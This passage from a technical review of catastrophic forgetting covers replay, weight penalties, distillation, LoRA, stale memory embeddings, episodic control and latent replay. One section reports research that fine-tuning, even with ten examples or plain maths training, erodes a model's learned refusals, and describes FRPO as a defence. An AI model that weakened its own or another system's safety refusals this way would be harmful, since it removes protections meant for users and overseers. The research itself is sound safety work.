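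How much a model forgets depends partly on how recently it generated the answers it trains on. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions once, then fine-tuned it on its correct answers. This still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting fell substantially when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less computation than generating them at every training step. Removing the penalty that many reinforcement learning systems place on moving away from the starting model made little difference in most of their tests.

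Training on correct example answers does not by itself prevent forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier in which each correct answer can come in several styles. Fitting the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, and so disturb older predictions.

#### Results that disagree

Reinforcement learning does not always preserve old skills. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training in BabyAI cut the seven-billion-weight agent's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. The researchers found that the agent had come to depend on this list and often failed to choose valid actions in WebShop, which does not provide one. An agent trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI also did much worse in WebShop than one trained in TextCraft alone.

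Old skills can also disappear while the set of training tasks stays the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the question has no effect on the weights. Training therefore stops reinforcing a skill the model has mastered, and updates for other questions can wear it away. If the model starts to fail occasionally, the question affects the weights again, but if every sampled answer is wrong, training gets no signal that could restore the skill.

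To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them to fine-tune two copies of each model, one with the answers in their original order and one with them shuffled. For a three-billion-weight Llama model trained on coding, the skills gained at some point in training totaled 41.8 points with the original order and 37.5 with the shuffled order. But by the end of training, the original-order copy had lost 12.4 of those points, compared with 4.3 for the shuffled copy, and its final score was lower. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, and a lower final score in four.

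This result is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on outside answers. Shen and colleagues looked at individual questions within the training subject, where gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Comparisons that use only average scores on other subjects miss these losses.

The explanation based on KL also has limits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how the two methods affect a model's circuits, groups of internal components that carry out a computation together. In a Qwen model with three billion weights trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and KL did not fully predict the forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning forgets more in a simple mathematical case,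 where a single bell curve represents the model's answers and has to move from an old task towards a new one. Reinforcement learning forgot less when they used two curves, so that one could move while the other stayed in place, a setup they consider closer to a real language model.

### Replay of old examples

Replay includes old examples in each batch, so the gradient also depends on the old tasks, and an update that would worsen performance on them raises the training loss. If the original data are missing, the old model can generate substitutes before the update starts.

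Drayson used both kinds of data to train Jupiter-N from Nemotron 3 Super. The training mixture included the starting model's own answers to a set of chat prompts, examples of its reasoning, and part of Nvidia's original training data. This replay made up 22% of the examples but only about a tenth of the text, because the recordings of command-line work were much longer. Training took nine and a quarter hours on eight H200 graphics processors. The model's score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on command-line tasks and from 54% to 72% on a short Welsh science test. Its scores for maths and following instructions did not fall.

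These results do not show how much the replay helped, because Drayson did not train the large model without it. Earlier runs on a related model with four billion weights give some indication. Instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without generated replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Maths fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The generated examples were mainly chat and instruction following, so they may have protected only the skills they exercised. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

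Shen and colleagues tested replay by storing the model's past successes and adding an equal number of them to each new batch, which doubles the number of examples per step. In their supervised experiment, this reduced forgetting in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, while the final score rose in three cases and fell in three. In full reinforcement learning, replay also reduced forgetting, and the final scores were comparable or higher.

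Retraining on all the old data does not always prevent forgetting. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analysed a small network that trains on every earlier task's full data each time a new task arrives. They prove that the network can still forget an old task if the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the useful pattern in the old one. Later tasks with related patterns can instead improve performance on a task that the network had learned badly. Task order therefore matters, and training on the tasks with the clearest patterns first can help. The proof covers simple two-way classification, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in large models.

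### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old examples during the update itself. Before the update, developers run the model on data that represent its old skills and estimate how much each weight matters to them. They then add a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · (1/P) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the update, P is the number of weights being trained, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher importance, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. It estimates the curvature of the old loss along that weight.

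If two weights have importances of 4 and 0.1, moving the first by 0.1 adds 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the sum, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a fortieth as much. Training can therefore change the less important weight more freely. The method has to store an old value and an importance for every weight being trained, which takes 16 gigabytes for a model with four billion weights at two bytes per number. The formula treats each weight separately, so it misses damage that arises when several weights change together.

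EWC did little to reduce forgetting in the robot experiments of Liu and colleagues. Pi0's average loss on the object tasks fell only from 70 to 61 points. GR00T's loss hardly changed, while its success on new tasks fell from 96% to 83%. Replay almost eliminated the loss in both models without a comparable drop in success on new tasks.

The skill router gives a more favourable result, but it is hard to interpret. Murtaza and colleagues tested three penalties: EWC, a plain penalty that treats all weights alike, and a penalty on moving the embeddings of useful skills. All three kept recall on the ten command-line tasks at 0.850 and raised recall on synthetic tasks to about 0.61, higher than unprotected training reached. But the protected runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and changed fewer parts of the model. The penalties gave almost identical results, and changing the strength of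 one had little effect, so the gentler training probably accounts for most of the benefit.

### Distillation from the old model

Distillation protects what the model does and leaves its weights free to move. Developers keep a frozen copy of the old model, run both versions on the same inputs and penalise differences between their outputs. One version of this is called Learning without Forgetting. In the router study, it compares how the old and new encoders score a useful skill against several others:

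L_distil = T² · KL(p_old‖p_new)

Each p is a probability distribution computed from one encoder's scores after dividing them by the temperature, T. This study uses a temperature of 2, which makes the probabilities more even, so the penalty also depends on how the old encoder ranked the less likely skills. The developers add this penalty to the loss for the new task. They have to keep the old model and run it on every batch, unless they save its outputs in advance.

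On the encoder, distillation performed like the other penalties, and its results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Murtaza and colleagues also tested distillation on a second model, which reorders the files the encoder finds. This model put a useful file in the top five for 86.1% of synthetic tasks with distillation and 83.4% without it. On real tasks, the figure was 85.3% either way. Ordinary fine-tuning had already improved the model on real tasks, so distillation had little forgetting to prevent.

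The inputs also limit which skills distillation can protect. If the new data contain only coding questions, the penalty keeps the model's answers to coding questions close to the old model's but has little direct effect on its ability to write Welsh. Developers can add inputs that exercise other skills, and the method then resembles replay with answers from the old model.

### Low-rank and sparse updates

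LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one it adapts. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the two thin matrices have 4,096 × 16 weights each, about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% of the original number. Training only the thin matrices saves a lot of memory and restricts the directions in which the adapted matrix can change.

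LoRA's low-rank restriction does not prevent large changes in behaviour. Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 for the code training that caused the large loss in maths. They chose LoRA because training all the weights also caused a substantial loss. The skill router that lost recall on real tasks was also trained with LoRA, at ranks 16 and 32. In the protected runs, which used rank 8, Murtaza and colleagues found that rank affected forgetting more than the strength of the penalty did.

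Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to rounding. A sparse update changes only some of the weights, and earlier work had suggested that this is why reinforcement learning forgets less. They had stored the weights in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so an increase of 0.003 to a weight of 1 is lost. When they repeated the training with more precise numbers, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse. Sparsity therefore does not explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, although deliberately freezing most weights may still help in other cases.

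### Separate modules for new skills

Developers can also leave the old network unchanged and put each new skill in its own module, such as a LoRA adapter that they never merge into the main weights. With the adapter switched off, the old network runs exactly as before. A hundred adapters of the size calculated above would take up less space than the matrices they modify.

The system then has to choose the right module for each request, and a wrong choice can look just like forgetting. Skills in separate modules also cannot improve one another through shared weights, which sometimes happened in the robots trained with replay. A household robot that needs two new skills for one task may have to combine adapters that nobody trained together.

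An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that modules from different stages of training can work poorly together. They tested Pi0, a model with one part that interprets images and instructions and another that produces movements. After the model had learned a new task and forgotten an old one, they restored the old version of one part at a time. Either replacement recovered some of the lost success on the old task, but neither combination performed as well as the original pair. Performance was worse with the new image-and-language part and the old movement part than with the reverse. The old movement part had been trained on internal vectors that the updated image-and-language part no longer produced in the same form.

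### Refusals are learned too

A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can weaken this behaviour like any other skill. In an extreme case, ten training examples removed a Llama 2 model's resistance to harmful requests. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on school mathematics could also weaken refusal.

In one experiment, researchers took a Mistral model without strong safety training and taught two copies to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained one copy with GRPO and the other with FRPO, a modified version designed to make a behaviour survive later updates. The two copies performed about equally on safety tests. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on school maths problems, which contained no harmful requests. As the maths training went on, the GRPO copy refused fewer and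 fewer harmful requests. The FRPO copy's refusals also declined, but much more slowly.

The second copy's maths score rose from 48.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the first copy's rise from 48.4% to 55.5%, so it did not keep its refusals by learning less. Another test covered 48 sampled combinations of training data, learning rate, training length and type of update. FRPO preserved more of the safety behaviour across this range. Its advantage was largest once fine-tuning had moved the model some distance from its starting point.

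FRPO prepares a model for updates that its developers cannot foresee. Instead of maximising the average reward r, it maximises

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where E is the average over the model's answers. This expression comes from asking how low the average reward could fall if later training moved the model by a limited KL. A model that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5. A model that earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half has the same average, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.14. Training therefore favours models that behave well consistently, because a small later change can easily shift an inconsistent model towards its bad answers. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, this needs no more computation than GRPO.

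FRPO also reduced the loss of mathematical skill. After the code training, the best FRPO model solved 64.5% of the maths problems, down from 73.0%, while the GRPO model solved 42.3%. The two models had almost the same coding scores. The best value of λ was ten times higher than for refusals because the rewards varied more.

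## Why do stored memories stop matching when the latent space changes?

When an agent saves an experience x, its encoder computes a vector f_old(x), which the index stores as the memory's key. Later searches compare this key with the encoded query. After an update, the agent encodes queries with new weights, so a search for the same experience compares f_new(x) with f_old(x), two vectors from different latent spaces.

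Training does not push the encoder to keep an input's new vector close to its old one, because the loss usually depends only on distances or angles between vectors from the same encoder. If R is a rotation, (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v for any two vectors u and v, so applying R to all of an encoder's vectors would leave such a loss unchanged. *ERA* (2026), a method for searching one model's index with another model's queries, is designed to correct the resulting mismatch. Fine-tuning starts from the old encoder and usually moves the vectors less than replacing the encoder would, but the loss still does not pull them back towards the stored keys.

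### A rotation that confuses two memories

Suppose the household robot has two memories. Memory A is of the reading glasses on the kitchen counter, and memory B is of the cat on the sofa. Each key is a two-number vector of length one, so a single angle describes it.

1. The old encoder placed A at 0° and B at 60°.
2. The developers update the encoder, and the new one rotates everything by 50°. It would place A at 50° and B at 110°. They would still be 60° apart, so the new encoder is no worse than the old one at telling them apart.
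3. A resident asks for the glasses. To keep the example simple, suppose a question gets the same vector as the memory it should find. The new encoder places the question at 50°.
4. The search program compares the question with the stored keys. The cosine is cos 50° = 0.64 for A and cos 10° = 0.98 for B, so the program returns the cat.

Both encoders produce two numbers per input, so the program raises no error. Rejecting weak matches would not help, because 0.98 looks like a strong match. A question about the cat lands at 110°, and the program still retrieves the cat memory, which has a cosine of 0.64, compared with −0.34 for the glasses. A tester who tried only that question would conclude that the memory worked.

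With a smaller rotation of 20°, the question about the glasses still retrieves A, which scores 0.94 against 0.77 for B. The answer changes only once the rotation passes 30°. *MIGRO* (2026), a memory system meant to outlast the language model that uses it, includes a proof that the top K results stay the same if no stored vector moves by more than ε and the gap between the Kth score and the next one is larger than 2ε. The proof covers small errors from compressing the stored vectors, but the same arithmetic applies when the query moves. In the example, the gap was originally 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which guarantees the right answer for movements below 0.25, or a rotation of about 14°. An index that holds thousands of sightings of the same kitchen has much smaller gaps, so a slight change in the encoder can reorder its results.

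Real updates do more than rotate the space. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) measures how close two embedding spaces are by finding the best rotation between them and calculating how much mismatch remains. If little remains, a small learned map between the two spaces, called an embedding adapter, may restore the match.

The robot also keeps adding memories after the update, and the new encoder computes their keys. Questions about recent events therefore work normally, while questions about older events return poor matches. This could look like ordinary forgetting to the residents.

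### When the search finds the right record

Three faults can affect a stored memory. The search can find the wrong item. It can find the right vector, but the model's later layers may misread it. The record may also contain a value, such as an expected reward, that reflects how an older version of the agent behaved.

The network can misread a stored vector even when the search finds the right record. Suppose the robot looks up a record by its time, without using embeddings, and feeds the internal vector saved with it back into the network. Under the old weights, a vector at 90° meant "kitchen" and one at 0° meant "hall". After a rotation of 50°, the later layers use 140° for "kitchen" and 50° for "hall". The saved "kitchen" vector at 90° now has a cosine of 0.64 with "kitchen" and 0.77 with "hall", so the network reads it as "hall". *MIGRO* also distinguishes choosing the right records from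 delivering them in a form the model can use. Delivery can fail because models differ in their vocabularies, in how they split text into tokens and in their embedding spaces.

*Memorizing Transformers* (2022) describes a model in which both faults can occur. The model stores the keys and values of earlier parts of a long document and looks them up while processing later parts. Training on one document takes several steps, so some of the stored items come from older weights. An outdated key can make the model retrieve the wrong item, and the model can misread an outdated value. The researchers rescaled keys and queries to a standard length, which removes differences in magnitude but not in direction. Rescaling would change nothing in the rotation example, where all the vectors already have length one.

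The models seemed to compensate for a small memory by adjusting their queries. Training from scratch with a large memory sometimes gave worse results than starting with 8,192 entries and enlarging the memory later. The researchers suspected that stale entries were the cause but did not establish this.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, avoided the problem by storing memories with one network, the writer, and retrieving them with another, the reader. The writer is a frozen language model with 407 million weights. The reader is a smaller network beside it, trained to search the stored keys and use the values. Training the reader does not make the memory stale, because the frozen writer still computes the same keys and values for the same text. The reader also learns to interpret those particular vectors. However, the writer cannot learn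 to store anything more useful, and each search takes about 55% as long as the frozen model needs to process the same text.

### Neural Episodic Control

*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that uses a memory of past situations to learn to play Atari games. A neural network turns the current screen into a key. The agent has a separate memory for each possible action, with up to 500,000 entries in each. Each entry pairs the key of an earlier screen with a value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action there.

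To choose a move, the agent looks up h in the memory of every action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate is a weighted average of the values vᵢ stored with the 50 nearest keys hᵢ:

Q = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ)

The kernel k gives nearby keys more weight. The term ‖h − hᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two keys, and the constant δ = 0.001 keeps the weight finite when the keys are identical.

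Suppose only two stored keys are near the current screen's key, at squared distances of 0.001 and 0.009, with values of 10 and 4. Their kernels are 1/0.002 = 500 and 1/0.010 = 100, so the estimate is (500 × 10 + 100 × 4)/600 = 9. Training then changes the network, and the same screen produces a key at squared distances of 0.009 and 0.001 from the two stored keys. The estimate falls to (100 × 10 + 500 × 4)/600 = 5, although the stored keys and values have not changed. If another action has an estimate of 7, the agent now chooses that action.

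#### How the keys age

The agent adds each new key to the end of the memory and trains its network after every 16 frames of play. When the agent returns to a screen it has seen before, the changed network gives the screen a slightly different key. The agent updates an existing value only when the keys match exactly. Otherwise it writes a new entry, and the old one stays in the memory unchanged.

Training also adjusts the stored keys, at a low learning rate. These adjustments reduce errors in the predicted rewards but do not aim to match the key that the new network would compute for the same screen. The agent could not recompute most keys, because the memory contains no screens and a separate buffer holds only the latest 100,000. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the network changing slowly, which they say keeps the stored keys relatively stable. When a memory is full, the agent overwrites the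 entry that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours, which should gradually remove keys that current queries no longer reach.

#### How the stored values age

To compute a value, the agent adds up the rewards from the next 100 steps, each weighted slightly less than the one before. It then adds its estimate for the state it has reached, multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The rewards reflect how the agent played at the time, and the estimate comes from what its memory held then. If the agent later learns to win from the same position, the old value will be too low even if the search finds the right screen, and recomputing every key would not correct it.

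Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. Let s be the current state, ŝ the stored state the search finds, H(ŝ) the return stored with it, and V* the best return the agent could expect from a state. Then

|H(ŝ) − V*(s)| ≤ |H(ŝ) − V*(ŝ)| + |V*(ŝ) − V*(s)|.

The first term on the right is the storage error, which measures how far the stored return is from the true value of the stored state. The second term is the representation error, which is large when the search matches states with different values. If the current state's true value is 10, the stored state's true value is 7, and the stored return is 4, then each error is 3 and the estimate is off by 6. Better keys can reduce the representation error, but the agent needs new experience to correct the stored return.

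Zhao and colleagues also built a check on stored returns into agents that play simulated StarCraft battles and football. If a step earns reward r and leads from s to s′, the stored return for s should be close to r + γH(s′), where H(s′) is the stored return for s′ and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The larger the gap between the two values, the less the memory influences training. Win rates fell on three very hard StarCraft maps when the researchers removed this check. The check can still miss outdated returns, because the stored values for s and s′ may both be out of date and still agree.

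### Encoders that never change

Keys cannot drift if the encoder stays fixed. An earlier Atari agent, Model-Free Episodic Control, computed its keys by random projection, which multiplies each screen by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between screens, so screens that look alike get similar keys.

After 40 million frames, Pritzel and colleagues' own agent, Neural Episodic Control, had a median score across the games of 83.3% of human level, compared with 61.9% for the agent with random projections. They attribute the difference to the learned encoder, which can focus on the few pixels that matter in a game, while a random projection compares the whole picture. However, average scores were almost equal, at 144.8% and 142.2%, and the agents also calculated their stored values differently, so the gap in the median is only a rough measure of how much a fixed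 encoder lowers performance.

Na, Seo and Moon (2024), in *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a closer comparison by changing only the agent's encoder. They averaged the win rate over two million steps of training on two StarCraft maps. With the best search radius for each encoder, random projection scored 0.41 on one map and 0.65 on the other, while their learned encoder scored 0.53 and 0.75. With a large search radius, a simpler learned encoder scored only 0.001 on the second map, compared with 0.58 for random projection. A learned encoder is therefore worth using only if its training produces a useful latent space.

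Na and colleagues point out that every update to a learned encoder breaks the match between states and their stored returns. They solved this by saving the original state with each key, so the agent can recompute all the keys after an update. Training the encoder and recomputing the keys together took less than two seconds, in a training run of up to 18 hours. Their states are lists of at most 322 numbers, so saving them takes little storage. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that saves compact sketches of its past attempts for the same purpose. A robot would have to keep its camera images to re-embed its memories this way.

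Developers can also freeze an encoder that someone else has already trained. In *Agentic Episodic Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 32 billion weights to describe each state of a small grid world in words, and a fixed text encoder to turn the description into a key. In a test on 300 states with known best actions, a state's nearest neighbour had the same best action more than 95% of the time. An encoder trained from scratch on 70,000 frames of play did much worse, and was only slightly better than an untrained one. Memories from one task could also help with another. With memories from picking objects up, the agent succeeded in 75% of attempts at walking to an object, compared with 83% with memories from the walking task itself.

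The frozen encoder thus caused little loss of accuracy in this setting, but running a large language model makes the agent slower, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for fast real-time control. The keys also depend on the language model, so replacing it with one that described the same scene differently would change them even if the text encoder stayed the same.

### Refreshing the index during training

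Developers who want to train the search itself can't keep the encoder fixed. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to fill in missing words using an index of 13 million Wikipedia passages. Training raised the scores of passages that helped the model predict the right word. This changed the encoder that had computed the index, so the index became stale after every training step.

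Re-embedding all the passages at every step would have taken far too long. Guu and colleagues used asynchronous refresh instead, in which training and re-embedding run side by side:

1. The training program sends a copy of its current weights to a second program, the index builder.
2. The index builder embeds all the passages with this copy and builds a new index. Meanwhile, training continues with the old one.
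3. The index builder sends back the new index and receives a newer copy of the weights, and the cycle starts again.

Guu and colleagues rebuilt the index about every 500 training steps, roughly 400 times in the whole run. Training used 64 processors, and embedding the passages took another 16. Each new index was already slightly out of date when it was ready, because the weights had kept changing during the build. The researchers therefore used the index only to select a few passages for each example, then rescored those passages with the current weights. A stale index could still leave out a useful passage, but it could not distort the scores of the selected passages.

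To test how much the refresh rate mattered, they repeated the training with an index refreshed 30 times less often, about once every 15,000 steps. They then trained the model to answer questions that people had typed into Google. The share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. Before this final training, the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages (top-5 recall) had fallen from 38.5% to 15.1%.

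An earlier system without this kind of pretraining had a top-5 recall of 13.9% and answered 31.3% of the questions correctly. Pretraining with the rarely refreshed index therefore improved the search only slightly, and the finished system answered fewer questions correctly than the earlier one. The experiment measures damage to training, because the model learned from poorly chosen passages for most of the run. It does not show how many questions a finished agent would get wrong if it searched an old index with a new encoder.

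For the final training on questions, Guu and colleagues built the index once and froze the passage encoder, but kept training the question encoder. This does not cause the mismatch in the rotation example, because the loss compares each question's vector with the stored passage vectors, so training keeps the two in the same space. An update is dangerous for an index when the training loss never involves the stored vectors.

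### Stable behaviour with moving representations

Representational drift is a gradual change in how a network represents the same input as its weights change. Neuroscientists have observed it in animals whose behaviour stays the same while the brain activity behind it shifts over days or weeks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) studied the same effect in artificial networks.

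In one study, researchers trained a recurrent network with 256 units on 18 short tasks, one after another, such as responding to the direction of a signal after a delay. With replay, the network's accuracy was at least 95% in nearly every test of a task it had learned. After each task, the researchers ran the same trials from the first task and recorded the network's internal states. The further apart two versions of the network were in training, the less their internal states resembled each other. Between versions 17 tasks apart, the average correlation was only 0.59.

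Testing the tasks did not reveal this change because the layers that read the internal states had changed along with them. A stored vector, however, stays fixed. Si and Qin did not connect their networks to a memory, so their results do not show how many searches would have failed. A correlation of 0.59 might be harmless if every other memory were very different from the query, but it could make many searches fail if many memories were similar. To find out, developers would have to test searches of the old store with the new encoder, as well as testing the agent's skills.

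Image classifiers trained with replay on 100 classes in 20 tasks also kept a stable accuracy while their representations changed. Their later layers drifted faster than their early ones, which matters because stored embeddings often come from late layers. The similarities between different images were much more stable than the vectors of individual images. Similarly, in the rotation example, the angle between the glasses and the cat stayed at 60° while both vectors moved.

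Methods that protect old skills differ in how much drift they allow. In the image classifiers, replay preserved old tasks best but let the representations move. Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the network's outputs close to those of the old model, allowed an intermediate amount of drift. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, kept the representations almost still when the penalty was strong, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. The methods also differed in how much the networks learned and how far their weights moved, so this comparison alone cannot show that preventing drift causes poor learning.

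Si and Qin tested this more directly by adding to replay a penalty for moving the internal vectors of images from the first task. As they strengthened the penalty, drift decreased and accuracy on the first task stayed high, but accuracy on new tasks fell. Holding old vectors in place can therefore reduce a network's plasticity. The experiment used fairly small networks trained from scratch on tasks in a single order, and Si and Qin note that another form of the penalty might reduce plasticity less.

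## What happens when an agent trains on internal states saved by its older self?

Si and Qin found that replay can preserve a network's old skills while its internal vectors drift. The drift does no harm if the agent saves raw inputs, such as camera images, because the current weights process them afresh each time. However, some systems save the network's internal activations instead, to reduce computation or storage, and further training puts these out of date. Suppose the household robot saves middle-layer activations for pictures of mugs and then learns to recognise kettles. Training changes the lower layers, so a mug now produces different activations, but the upper layers are still trained on the old ones. The robot could then get worse at recognising mugs through its camera, even if it still recognises them from the saved activations.

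### Latent replay

Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, tested replay of activations on MobileNetV1, a small image classifier. They used CORe50, a benchmark of short videos of objects from 50 classes. Training data arrived in 391 batches, each with 300 frames from a 15-second video of one object. Their method works as follows:

1. The developers choose a replay layer. The memory holds 1,500 activation patterns from this layer, with their labels.
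2. For each training step, the program takes 21 new images and 107 stored patterns, the same proportion as 300 to 1,500. Only the new images pass through the lower layers.
3. At the replay layer, the program joins the two sets into one group of 128, which the upper layers process together.
4. The backward pass works out from the errors how to change each weight, starting at the output. For the stored patterns, it stops just before the replay layer. The upper layers therefore learn from old and new examples, while the lower layers could learn only from new ones.
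5. After batch number i, the program replaces 1,500/i randomly chosen patterns with patterns from that batch.

To keep the stored patterns valid, training has to change the lower layers slowly or not at all. In these experiments, the researchers stopped changing the lower weights after the first batch. They then compared replay layers at different depths:

| Replay layer | Numbers per stored pattern | Computation per replayed pattern | Final accuracy |
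|---|---|---|---|
| Input images | 49,152 | 100% | 77.3% |
| conv5_1 | 32,768 | 59% | 72.8% |
| conv5_4 | 32,768 | 32% | 72.2% |
| conv5_6 | 8,192 | 14% | 65.2% |
| pool6, the last pooling layer | 1,024 | 0.03% | 59.8% |

Accuracy was about 56% without replay and about 85% for a network trained on all the data at once. Among the replay layers, pool6 gives the lowest accuracy because only the final classification layer can then keep learning. *Architect, Regularize and Replay (ARR)* (Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) later made the replay layer an adjustable setting in a more general method.

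The storage savings are less certain than the savings in computation. A pattern at conv5_4 has a third fewer numbers than an image, but networks often use four bytes for each activation, while images normally need only one byte per number. Without compression, 1,500 patterns would take up about 197 megabytes, compared with 74 megabytes for the images. Pellegrini and colleagues expect that the activations could be compressed about tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy, but they tested only the first step, which makes more of the values zero.

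### Why activations aged under frozen weights

Replay of activations saved at layers conv5_1 to conv5_4 ended four to five points below replay of images, even though the weights below those layers had not changed since the first batch. The gap could have come from freezing those weights or from ageing of the saved activations, because one part of the lower layers was still changing.

MobileNet repeatedly normalises its internal values using a running mean and spread, which the researchers let adapt to each new video. Suppose a unit computes 6 for a picture of a mug. If the running mean is 4 and the spread is 2, the normalised value is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and the memory stores activations based on that value. If later videos raise the mean to 5, the same picture gives (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5, but the stored activations are still based on the old value of 1.

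To separate the two causes, Pellegrini and colleagues ran a control that replayed images through the whole network but still stopped the backward pass at conv5_4. This kept the lower weights as frozen as before but made every activation fresh. Final accuracy was very close to ordinary image replay's, so the gap was due to the ageing of stored activations.

Freezing the statistics as well would have prevented the ageing, but it gave a lower final accuracy because the benefit of adapting the normalisation to new videos outweighed the harm from stale patterns. The researchers limited the damage by halving how far the statistics moved per step, compared with image replay. They also suggest slowing the statistics further as training goes on. This makes sense because the memory turns over more slowly with time. The program replaces 150 patterns after the tenth batch but only five after the 300th,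 so most of the memory is old late in training.

### Learning on phones and robots

Pellegrini and colleagues also built an Android app that learns new objects on a 2018 phone, using only the phone's main processor. The user films an object for 20 seconds, which gives 100 frames. During filming, the phone passes each frame through the frozen layers and saves the result. Each pass takes about a fifth of a second. The phone then trains for 40 steps, each with 20 new frames and 100 stored patterns.

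Those steps use stored patterns 4,000 times. Running an image through the lower layers each time, at the same speed, would take the phone more than 13 minutes. The researchers report that with latent replay, training ends less than a second after filming, although their average times for each stage add up to about 1.7 seconds. The app uses pool6, the fastest layer but the least accurate one on CORe50.

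More recent systems apply the idea to even smaller devices. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) describes an object detector for microcontrollers that compresses each example to about 150 bytes, compared with more than 10 kilobytes for a small image. A 64-kilobyte memory can therefore hold more than 400 examples instead of about six. *Replay4NCL* (2025) applies latent replay to spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. By processing fewer time steps, it ran up to 2.34 times faster than an earlier method and needed 20% to 22% less memory for stored activations.

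In robotics, *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) adapts a vision-language-action model to new tasks by replaying stored image embeddings together with commands and movements. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, while the image takes up 150,528 bytes. The stored embeddings stay valid because the vision encoder is frozen during training. When the researchers trained the encoder too, an image's embeddings before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.98, which they consider close enough to keep using the stored ones. That is an angle of about 11 degrees, which could still matter for telling apart two views of the same worktop. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar robot system that stores compact tokens, computed from images and instructions, instead of full recordings. These tokens also go out of date if training changes the layers that compute them.

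### Starting in the middle of a game

Recurrent agents have a further problem because their output depends on a running state as well as the current input. In the Atari game NameThisGame, a diver must collect oxygen at intervals. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) reports that a recurrent agent came back for the oxygen in time, while an agent without a recurrent state often missed it, apparently because it could not tell when oxygen had last been supplied.

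An agent with a recurrent network can learn from replayed stretches of earlier games. If a stretch starts in the middle of a game, the network needs a recurrent state to start from. Computing the right one would mean running the current network from the beginning of the game, which is usually too slow because an Atari game can last 108,000 frames.

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied cheaper options in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced an agent called R2D2. It trains on stretches of 80 steps, and they compared these ways to begin:

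- **Zero start** sets the recurrent state to all zeros. The state is never stale, but the network has to act as if the game had just begun.
- **Stored state** uses the recurrent state that the agent saved when it played that part of the game. This state reflects the right history, but older weights computed it.
- **Burn-in** runs the current network over the preceding steps, typically 40, without training on them. This gives the state time to recover before training begins. It can follow either a zero start or a stored state.

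They measured the resulting error by its effect on the network's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward from each possible action:

ΔQ = ‖q(ĥ) − q(h)‖ / |max q(ĥ)|

Here h is the recurrent state that the agent recorded at some step of the game, ĥ is the state the network reaches at the same step during training, and q gives the list of Q-values for a state. The numerator is the length of the difference between the two lists. Dividing by the size of the largest Q-value in the replayed stretch keeps games with high scores from automatically showing a larger ΔQ. If q(ĥ) is (10, 8) and q(h) is (7, 4), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. If 10 is the largest Q-value in the stretch, ΔQ is 0.5. Since h also came from older weights, ΔQ measures how much the two states disagree, not how far either is from the correct state.

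In tests on three-dimensional navigation tasks, the zero start gave the largest discrepancy. It shrank over the course of a stretch as the network took in new observations, but at the end it was still larger than with a stored state. Burn-in after a zero start reduced the discrepancy mainly at the beginning of the stretch. It also improved learning, perhaps because the network no longer trained on the very inaccurate outputs at the start. Stored states helped more, even though an older version of the network had produced them, and combining them with burn-in gave the most reliable improvement.

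### How much a stale state matters

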